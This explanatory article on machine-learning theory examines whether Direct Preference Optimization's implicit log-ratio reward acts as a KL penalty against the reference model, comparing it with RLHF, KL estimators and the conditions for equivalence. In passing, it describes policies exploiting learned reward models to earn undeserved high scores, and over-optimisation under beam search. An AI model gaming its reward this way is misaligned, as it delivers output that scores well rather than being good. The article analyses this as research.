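# The implicit reward in DPO, and whether it works as a KL penalty against the reference model

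## RLHF, KL divergence and the claim about DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on judgements of which of two responses is better. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University introduced it in 2023 as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train the first version of ChatGPT. Both methods compare the model in training with a frozen model, usually a copy of its own starting point. RLHF subtracts an explicit penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows as the model drifts from the frozen one. The DPO loss has no separate penalty, only a ratio between the two models' probabilities, but papers and textbooks commonly say that this ratio has the same effect.

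### Policies and preference pairs

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of these step probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

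In reinforcement learning, a policy, written π, is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. For a language model, the action is the response. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, which is tiny when there are hundreds of tokens, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Natural logarithms give values in nats.

The frozen model is the reference model, π_ref. The log-ratio $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ measures how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference. Zero means no change, and every 2.3 nats is a factor of about ten. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so small per-token shifts add up. An average of 0.02 nats per token over 300 tokens totals 6 nats, making the response about 400 times more likely than under the reference.

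The training data for both methods consist of preference pairs: a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. To get from pairs to numbers, both methods use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the gap between two rewards determines how often annotators prefer one response to the other:

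$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions. In RLHF a separate network, the reward model, learns $r$ by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability over all the pairs.

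### Reverse and forward KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence summarises the distance between two distributions as an average log-ratio. There are two ways to take the average, and they give different numbers:

$$\text{reverse KL: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

$$\text{forward KL: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

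Reverse KL averages over responses sampled from the policy, forward KL over responses sampled from the reference. Neither is ever negative, and each is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Take a prompt with just two possible responses, A and B:

| Reference (A / B) | Policy (A / B) | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 50% / 50% | 99.99% / 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |
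| 99% / 1% | 50% / 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

In the top row, the policy has almost stopped giving response B. The reverse KL averages over samples from the policy, which rarely include B, so B contributes little to it: 0.99 × log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.5) = 0.64. The forward KL averages over samples from the reference, which include B half the time, and each one adds a large term. Making B another hundred times less likely raises the reverse KL only from 0.64 to 0.69, and in this example it can never exceed log 2, about 0.693. The forward KL can grow without limit. The bottom row swaps the two distributions, so the policy often gives a response that the reference rarely gives, and the reverse KL is the more sensitive measure.

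### The explicit penalty in RLHF

RLHF seeks the policy that maximises the average reward minus β times the reverse KL:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts. A large β makes drift expensive and a small β makes it cheap. The usual optimiser in RLHF has been Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm, which repeats four steps:

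1. The policy generates a response to a training prompt.
2. The reward model reads the finished response and returns a single score.
3. The training code computes the log-ratio of each token, multiplies it by β and subtracts it from the reward at that token. The score itself usually counts at the last token. One number has thereby become a list with an entry for every token, as *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes.
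4. A second network predicts the reward still to come, and PPO raises the probability of tokens that did better than the prediction and lowers that of tokens that did worse.

Suppose that β is 0.1 and a response scores 2.0 with a total log-ratio of 6 nats. Its net reward is 2.0 − 0.1 × 6 = 1.4. Another response that scores 1.7 with a log-ratio of 1 nat has a net reward of 1.6, so training favours it, although the reward model scored it lower.

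PPO also clips its updates, which limits how far the policy can move from the version that generated the current batch. Many small steps can still take the policy far from where it started, and only the KL term compares it with a fixed reference model. The gradient of the KL term is an average, over the policy's own samples, of the log-ratio times the gradient of $\log\pi(y\mid x)$. The KL term therefore pushes down a response that the policy has made 100 times likelier than the reference did with a weight of 4.6β, and one that it has made 10,000 times likelier with a weight of 9.2β. It also applies to whatever the policy has begun to produce, even if nothing similar appears in a dataset, because the next batch of samples will contain it.

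According to Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, Natasha Jaques and co-workers first proposed the KL penalty for sequence models in 2017, to preserve what a model had learned from data before reinforcement learning began. Daniel Ziegler and co-workers applied it to language models with learned rewards in 2019. Learned rewards are another reason for the penalty, because a reward model has seen only a limited range of responses, and a policy that optimises hard against it can find odd text that earns undeserved high scores. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, the penalty should let the policy move enough to improve its behaviour while keeping it in the region where the reward model is reliable. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the diversity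 of samples as their example of what the penalty protects. Without the penalty, the best policy for the objective puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, and *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats this degenerate case as reason enough to keep the term in the theory.

### Penalties that do not follow the reverse KL

No one can compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because the sum runs over every possible sequence of tokens. Training code estimates it from samples, and its designers must decide where to put the estimate. PPO-style RLHF puts it in the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used for its reasoning model R1, puts it in the loss, where automatic differentiation takes its gradient directly. (GRPO also drops PPO's second network and scores each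 response against others sampled for the same prompt.)

The change of place matters a good deal because an estimator of the KL divergence can have the right value but the wrong gradient, as Tang and Munos showed in June 2025. Practitioners use three estimators, which John Schulman described in a 2020 blog post: k1 = ℓ, k2 = ℓ²/2 and k3 = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ, where ℓ is the log-ratio of a sample. Averaged over the policy's samples, k1 and k3 both give the reverse KL, and GRPO adopted k3 because it is usually less noisy. The reverse KL depends on the policy through both the log-ratio and the choice of which responses get sampled, but differentiating the estimate captures only the first. For k1, the resulting gradient is zero on average, so a k1 term in the loss adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference. For k3, the result is the gradient of the forward KL. Only k2 has the right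 gradient, although its value is wrong.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, proved that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are equivalent when the samples come fresh from the current policy. They also compared the weights that the different versions place on a sampled response. The formulas give these values, where a positive weight pushes the response's probability down and a negative one pushes it up:

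| Policy's probability relative to the reference's | k1 in reward, or k2 in loss | k3 in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| equal | 0 | 0 |
| one tenth | −2.3 | −9 |
| one hundredth | −4.6 | −99 |

With k3 in the loss, the pull toward the reference model levels off at 1 for a response that the policy overproduces, but it is very strong for a sampled response that the policy has almost stopped producing.

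Shah and colleagues tested this in practice by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. With k1 in the loss, Llama became unstable at three of the four values of β. With k3 in the reward, both models partly or wholly collapsed at every value. Training was stable with k3 in the loss, as in GRPO, but the results were worse than with k1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average accuracy with k1 in the reward was higher by a relative 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics than on science. The experiment covered only two models of modest size and one kind of training task, and a smaller β gave better results in both stable versions, so it is better evidence about how to implement a penalty than about whether to have one.

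Some implementations have since corrected the standard k3 term. DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced it with an unbiased estimator, according to the reading notes *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a variant in the training library verl that reports k3's value but uses k2's gradient. When code applies k2 or this variant token by token, it still leaves out the effect of an early token on the divergence at later ones, as Tang and Munos point out. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further bias in GRPO, which comes from reusing samples from an older version of the policy.

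This complicates any comparison with DPO, because "the KL penalty in RLHF" can mean more than one thing. DPO's derivation starts from the reverse-KL objective. A k1 penalty in the reward, used with fresh samples, pursues that same objective, but a k3 penalty in the loss does not. In small problems where Tang and Munos could compute the answer, the k3 penalty led to a different final policy, the optimum of the forward-KL version of the objective.

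### Recipes without a penalty

Many recent recipes for training reasoning models have no KL penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo and Skywork-OR1. The reasons vary. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team found that the penalty limited how much response length grew. The Skywork team saw the KL divergence fall almost to zero with the penalty on, while scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition stopped improving. Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) reports nearly the opposite, that under GRPO "the policy diverges substantially regardless", and doesn't consider the penalty worth keeping a reference model in memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits the penalty because two models did not fit on two GPUs.

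These recipes mostly reward answers that a program can check. A checker is much harder to fool than a learned reward model, so one of the main motives for the penalty is weaker there. The penalty can still be useful. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and improved substantially, and ProRL keeps it while periodically resetting the reference to a more recent policy, which Liu and colleagues cite as evidence that it prevents overfitting in long runs. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty stabilized training on stale samples, which was unstable without one. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without its KL term when rewards were sparse, but that term measured distance from the policy that had generated the batch, so the result supports limiting the size of steps and has little bearing on whether to keep a model close to its starting point.

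The Skywork and Magistral reports are the most useful pair for the question about DPO. In Skywork, a KL term kept the policy close to the reference, while in Magistral the policy moved far from it despite the term. Even with an explicit penalty, the distance depends on β, the estimator, the rewards and how long training runs.

### What people claim about DPO

DPO uses neither a reward model nor sampling. For each pair in a fixed set of preference data, it computes the log-ratio of each response and adjusts the policy so that the chosen response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's. β times the log-ratio replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, so it is called the implicit reward. Training needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to responses already in the data, so it takes little compute and is easy to run. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement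 Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

Papers on DPO usually say that it implicitly penalizes KL divergence from the reference model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* that "DPO implicitly incorporates the KL regularization with strength β > 0". Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, likewise describe the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. Lambert goes further and lists as a practical feature of DPO that "KL distance is static", with β setting it. These statements could mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

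**The ideal optimum of DPO is a KL-regularised policy.** If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data are plentiful and cover every response the policy might give, and training finds the exact minimum of the loss, then the resulting policy maximises the RLHF objective with the same β. This is proved mathematically, so experiments on trained models cannot refute it. But the theorem does not guarantee that the policy stays close to the reference. When β is small, the optimum of the RLHF objective can be far from the reference, and a real training run uses a finite set of pairs and stops short of the minimum.

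**Training with DPO keeps the measured KL small.** One can test this claim by sampling responses from the trained model and averaging their log-ratios. The result, in nats, is specific to the model, dataset, β, learning rate and length of training. DPO doesn't compute this estimate during training, because the policy generates no responses then. PPO estimates the KL with every batch and can raise β if it climbs too high.

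Testing whether a model has kept its earlier abilities requires tasks outside the fine-tuning data, such as arithmetic or coding for a model trained on chat preferences. A small KL does not guarantee that those abilities survive. It is averaged only over the prompts used to measure it, and even on those prompts, reverse KL can stay small when the policy loses a kind of response. If a policy stops giving a kind of response that the reference gave once in a hundred times, and redistributes that probability proportionally over the rest, its reverse KL is 0.01 nats. A large KL does not prove damage either. A policy that opens every answer with a phrase the reference used once in a thousand times, and then continues exactly as the reference would, has a reverse KL of 6.9 nats and may have lost no abilities. In the mathematics experiments of Shah and colleagues, k3 in the loss kept Qwen closer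 to its starting point, by forward KL, than k1 in the reward did, but the model trained with k1 in the reward did better on science questions outside its training data.

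## How DPO turns a log-ratio into a reward

For any reward and any reference model, a short formula gives the policy that best trades off average reward against reverse KL. Solving this formula for the reward gives β times a log-ratio plus a constant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds DPO's training loss on that rearrangement.

### The derivation

The RLHF objective treats each prompt separately, so one prompt $x$ is enough. Write $q$ for a candidate policy. RLHF looks for the $q$ that maximises

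$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Since $r$ equals $\beta\log\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(q)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution over responses if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, the partition function $Z(x)$, turns it into a policy:

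$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of π*, the objective is

$$J(q)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on $q$, and the KL divergence is zero when $q=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Under $\pi^*$, the probability of each response is its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. This result is older than DPO, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2007 paper by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal for it. The result is hard to use directly for language models because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{1500}$ responses of 300 tokens.

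Rafailov and colleagues got round the sum by solving for the reward. With $\ell^*(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response under π*, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ell^*(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The partition function is still there, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, and in the gap it cancels. What remains is

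$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\,\big[\ell^*(y_w)-\ell^*(y_l)\big]$$

The bracket is the margin Δ of the optimal policy. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of π* and minimises the negative log-probability of the observed preferences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad \ell_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

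The loss has the same form as the reward model's loss in RLHF, and computing it takes four log-probabilities per preference pair. In the code that Rafailov and colleagues published with the paper, a comment describes β as "temperature controlling strength of KL penalty", but the loss function does not compute a KL divergence.

### A check on three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and β is 0.5.

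| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward/β) | 3.695 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Optimal policy | 0.881 | 0.095 | 0.024 |
| Log-ratio (nats) | 0.566 | −1.434 | −1.434 |
| Implicit reward | 0.283 | −0.717 | −0.717 |

The third row adds up to $Z=4.195$, and dividing the row by this sum gives the optimal policy. B and C have equal rewards, so they keep their ratio of four to one. Each implicit reward is lower than the true reward by the same amount, β log Z = 0.717, so the gap between A and B is still exactly 1.

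For three responses to the same prompt, rewards of (1, 0, 0), (101, 100, 100) and (0.283, −0.717, −0.717) predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy, because they differ only by a constant. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every family of rewards related in this way contains exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref), the one whose partition function equals 1. DPO therefore loses no generality by using that form. But implicit rewards can't be compared across prompts, because each prompt has its own constant.

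Multiplying all the rewards by a number $c$, however, does change the optimal policy. Lamparth and colleagues point out that it has the same effect as dividing β by $c$. With rewards of (2, 0, 0), the probability of A in the example rises from 0.881 to 0.982. Two reward functions can therefore rank every response identically but have quite different optimal policies.

### A cost in RLHF, a reward in DPO

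PPO-style RLHF and DPO both compute β times the log-ratio, but PPO subtracts it from the reward-model score, while DPO uses it as the reward. At β = 0.1, a log-ratio of 6 nats lowers a response's score by 0.6 in PPO and gives it a reward of 0.6 in DPO. If this response is the chosen one in a pair, the DPO loss falls when its log-ratio rises further.

The two uses agree at the optimum. In the table, the reward minus the KL penalty is 1 − 0.283 = 0.717 for A and 0 − (−0.717) = 0.717 for both B and C. These values must be equal, because otherwise moving some probability to the response with the highest value would improve the objective. The penalties of any two responses therefore differ by exactly as much as their rewards, so we can calculate the difference in reward from the penalties.

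Away from the optimum, it matters whether the log-ratio counts as a reward or a penalty. RLHF holds the reward model fixed while the penalty on a response grows with its log-ratio, so at some point the penalty for a further increase outweighs the reward. DPO has no fixed reward to compare with a penalty. Disagreement in the labels limits the margin instead. If the reward gap between A and B is 1, annotators prefer A 73% of the time, so B is the chosen response in 27% of the A–B pairs, and training on those pairs reduces A's margin over B. The average loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = 0.73, or βΔ = 1, where Δ is A's log-ratio minus B's. If every label favoured A, the loss would keep falling however large the margin grew.

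### Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues described DPO as an algorithm that "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms". This does not necessarily mean that a policy trained with DPO has solved a KL-constrained problem and is therefore reasonably close to the reference.

To see what is wrong with this, take any policy $\pi_\theta$ at all and use its implicit reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref), as the reward in the RLHF objective:

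$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The reference model cancels out. The right-hand side is never positive and reaches its maximum of zero when $q=\pi_\theta$, so every policy is the KL-regularised optimum of its own implicit reward. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi et al., 2026) proves this identity for a method that trains models on code with several tests. The paper adds that the implicit reward changes with every policy update, so the identity does not mean that training maximises a fixed reward.

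The proof requires only that the policy and the reference give every response some probability, which language models ordinarily do. It does not depend on training, data or the size of β. For example, with the same reference as before, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the policy (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) has nearly collapsed onto the response that is least likely under the reference. Its reverse KL is 2.28 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30 for this reference. The policy is still the exact optimum of the RLHF objective at β = 0.5 for the reward (−3.11, −3.00, 1.15), and at β = 50 for a reward a hundred times larger.

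Any policy, trained by any method or untrained, thus solves the KL-constrained problem for its own implicit reward, so saying that DPO solves this problem puts no bound on the policy's distance from the reference. The KL term imposes a bound when the reward is fixed in advance. The reference model has zero KL penalty, and the optimal policy must score at least as well on the objective, so its gain in average reward must be at least β times its reverse KL. The reverse KL is therefore at most the gain divided by β. In the three-response example, the gain is 0.381, which allows a reverse KL of up to 0.76 nats, and the actual value is 0.33. With rewards between 0 and 5 and β = 0.1, the limit would be 50 nats, which is loose but finite. An implicit reward gives no such limit because it grows as the policy moves away from the reference.

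### What equivalence with RLHF requires

The theorem about DPO's ideal optimum says more than the identity, because it concerns the true reward, which the policy cannot alter. For DPO to arrive at the policy that is optimal for that reward, five conditions have to hold:

1. Annotators' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward.
2. The data contain enough labels for the observed frequencies to match the true preference probabilities.
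3. The pairs cover every response that the policy might give, and chains of comparisons connect them all.
4. Some setting of the model's parameters produces the optimal policy.
5. Training reaches the minimum of the loss.

The Bradley–Terry model is a doubtful description of pooled preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this but assumes the model for most of the paper. Suppose half the annotators have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for three responses and the other half have no preference. The pool prefers the best response to the middle one 69% of the time, and the middle one to the worst equally often. From these two figures, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the best response beats the worst 83% of the time. The actual figure is 74%, so no single reward function fits all three of the pool's figures. RLHF has this problem too, because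 its reward model trains on the same formula.

The number of labels matters because the data must reproduce a probability. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. A hundred labels on one pair would measure a preference of 73% with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, while a single label gives an observed frequency of either 0% or 100%. As for coverage, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) explains that guarantees for methods like DPO typically require data that represent every policy training might return, not just the good ones.

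DPO requires less to match RLHF as people practise it, with a reward model learned from the same preference pairs. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods have the same optima in this setting, even when the pairs are few and their coverage is poor. Their proof assumes exact optimisation, a policy class that contains the DPO optimum, and a reward model that can express the same set of rewards as the policy's log-ratios. Under these assumptions, both methods can still make the same errors about the true reward.

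In experiments, RLHF with fresh samples usually does better than DPO on fixed data, so at least one of the assumptions must fail in practice. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations on a summarisation task with Pythia models. They used DPO's loss to optimise the policy in both methods, so the choice of optimiser could not account for the gap. The best-supported explanation was that judging a summary is easier than writing one, which makes a reward model easier to learn from a limited number of pairs than a good policy, even when both use the same kind of network. They also found evidence that RLHF's advantage does not come entirely from keeping the policy closer to the reference, though they could not rule out that this contributes.

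Yang and colleagues argue for a further condition: the RLHF-optimal policy must itself give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. When it does not, they write, DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives. Their own equations do not support this. The optimal policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

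whatever the sign of the left-hand side, and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model works equally well when that side is negative. Suppose the reference makes the rejected response 1,000 times likelier than the chosen one, the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.5. The optimal policy still makes the rejected response 135 times likelier, and the minimum of the DPO loss, given accurate preference frequencies, is at the same place. Yang and colleagues are right that minimising the loss can leave the policy preferring the worse response. That is a property of the KL-regularised objective which DPO shares with RLHF, and someone who dislikes it has a reason to change the objective, as they go on to do.

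### When the policy cannot represent the reward

The condition on the policy class matters even for a model with billions of parameters, because there are vastly more possible responses than parameters. The model therefore cannot set the probability of each response independently, and training that changes the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others. The derivation of π*, by contrast, allowed $q$ to be any distribution.

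Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO does when no parameter setting reproduces the true reward. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit rewards that the model can express, $r^*$ the true reward, and $n_{a,b}$ the number of times the data compare responses $a$ and $b$. With $p_r(a\succ b)$ for the preference probability that a reward $r$ predicts, the DPO solution for a prompt is

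$$r_{\text{DPO}}=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\sum_{a,b} n_{a,b}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{r^*}(a\succ b)\,\big\|\,p_r(a\succ b)\big)$$

If the set contains the true reward, every term can be zero at once and the counts make no difference. Otherwise the estimation problem is misspecified. The model then has to fit some pairs at the expense of others, and which pairs it favors depends on the counts.

They illustrate this with three responses and a policy with one parameter, θ. The rewards are 2 for $y_1$, 3 for $y_2$ and 1 for $y_3$. The policy's probabilities are proportional to $(e^{\theta},e^{-\theta},1)$, so it can raise the probability of $y_1$ only by lowering that of $y_2$. Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third. Up to a constant, the implicit reward is (βθ, −βθ, 0), and no value of θ matches all three gaps between the true rewards.

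Suppose that nearly all comparisons are between $y_1$ and $y_3$. The true gap is 1 in favour of $y_1$, so the loss is lowest near βθ = 1. That raises the probability of $y_1$ above that of $y_3$, as the data demand, and pushes down $y_2$, the best response of all. If most comparisons involve another pair, θ becomes negative and the policy improves. At β = 1 the formulas give the following results:

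| Pair that dominates the data | Policy ($y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$) | Average reward | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.00 | 0 |
| $y_1$ and $y_3$ | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 1.85 | 0.27 |
| $y_1$ and $y_2$ | 0.186, 0.506, 0.307 | 2.20 | 0.08 |
| $y_2$ and $y_3$ | 0.016, 0.867, 0.117 | 2.75 | 0.66 |
| RLHF optimum for the same one-parameter policy | 0.091, 0.664, 0.245 | 2.42 | 0.26 |

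The reward, β and the reference are the same in every row, yet DPO's distance from the reference varies by a factor of eight. When $y_2$ and $y_3$ dominate, DPO moves much further than the KL-regularised optimum. When $y_1$ and $y_3$ dominate, it moves almost exactly as far as the optimum but in the opposite direction, and the average reward falls below its starting value. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the average reward, since the starting policy is always available and has no KL penalty.

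The calculation assumes unlimited labels from a perfect Bradley–Terry model and exact minimisation of the loss, so noise or scarce data cannot explain the failure. DPO fails here even though the reference covers every response, giving each a probability of one third.

How much this matters for a large language model is less clear. Yang and colleagues expect the approximation error to be small because a big network can fit a finite set of training pairs closely. But a close fit to those pairs is little evidence about responses outside the data. The accurate reward model is also an assumption, since a reward network can be misspecified too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), a theoretical comparison with experiments on small models, finds that whether RLHF or DPO performs better depends on the kind of misspecification.

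Gopalan and colleagues also propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds a free number to the implicit reward of each training response to account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. A penalty keeps these numbers from representing anything the policy could learn. In the three-response example, adding 1.5 to the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ lets βθ = −0.5 fit all three comparisons exactly, whatever their counts. This value of βθ is also the RLHF optimum for large β.

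In one comparison of DPO and AuxDPO, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. With training on some MMLU-Pro questions and testing on others, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These results fit the theory, but they do not show that misspecification caused the difference, because AuxDPO's extra adjustable number per response could also help by making the model less sensitive to bad labels.

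### The log-ratio of a single token

The derivation treats a whole response as one action, whereas a language model chooses one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeated it for tokens. Let $s$ be the prompt and the tokens so far, $a$ the next token, and $s'$ the text with that token added. The value $V^*(s)$ is the best result on the RLHF objective that a policy can expect from $s$ onwards, counting future reward and future KL costs. The optimal policy then satisfies

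$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

In reinforcement learning, the right-hand side is the token's advantage, which is its immediate reward plus the change in value (the policy's expected future return). If the reward comes only at the end of the response, as it usually does in RLHF, the log-ratio of every earlier token reflects only the change in value. When the advantages are summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel and leave the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is β log Z(x), which cancels between two responses to the same prompt, as before.

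In the three-response example, let A be "Yes", B "No thanks" and C "No way", with each word a token. The value of the prompt is 0.717. After "No" the value is 0, because neither continuation earns a reward, so "No" has an implicit reward of −0.717, while "thanks" and "way" both have 0. "Yes" has 1 − 0.717 = 0.283. The whole penalty falls on "No", the token that ruled out the reward, although the preference labels apply only to complete responses.

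In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same effect in Pythia-2.8B, trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In one example, they altered a correct summary of a salary negotiation so that a job offer of $38,000 became $250,000 and an entry-level position became a management position. The implicit rewards changed mainly at the wrong words. They inspected only a few summaries, and did so qualitatively, so the result shows that DPO can locate errors but not how reliably. They also used beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the most likely ones, to find responses with high probability under the DPO policy. Five beams raised the win rate by 10–15%, but with more beams the summaries became very long and the win rate dropped. The same thing happens when a policy optimises too hard against a learned reward model.

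Rafailov and colleagues observe that every language model is optimal for some token-level reward, so a token's log-ratio is always an advantage under some reward. As with whole responses, only the preference data can make that reward the right one. The sign is again the opposite of PPO's, since PPO subtracts a token's log-ratio as a penalty and DPO counts it as credit.

### A derivation without a KL penalty

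Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, arrive at the log-ratio by another route, which begins with Bayes' rule. Suppose that the chosen responses are samples from the reference model and the rejected ones are samples from some worse policy, $\pi_l$. Someone who sees two responses $a$ and $b$ without labels can work out the probability that $a$ is the chosen one:

$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}{\pi_l(b)}\right)$$

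This already has the form of a preference model, with a log-ratio as the reward, but the ratio is between the reference and the worse policy. To bring in the target policy π*, Won and colleagues assume that the step from the worse policy to the reference resembles the step from the reference to the target:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_l(y)}=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\text{constant}$$

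Substituting this into the line above gives DPO's formula. They also prove that, under the assumption, the log-ratio is the only form of reward that recovers the target when fitted to the preferences. They call the normalised ratio π*/π_ref the differential information distribution, because it describes what one would have to learn to get from the reference to the target. For example, if the target were the reference restricted to safe responses, the ratio would be nonzero only for the safe ones.

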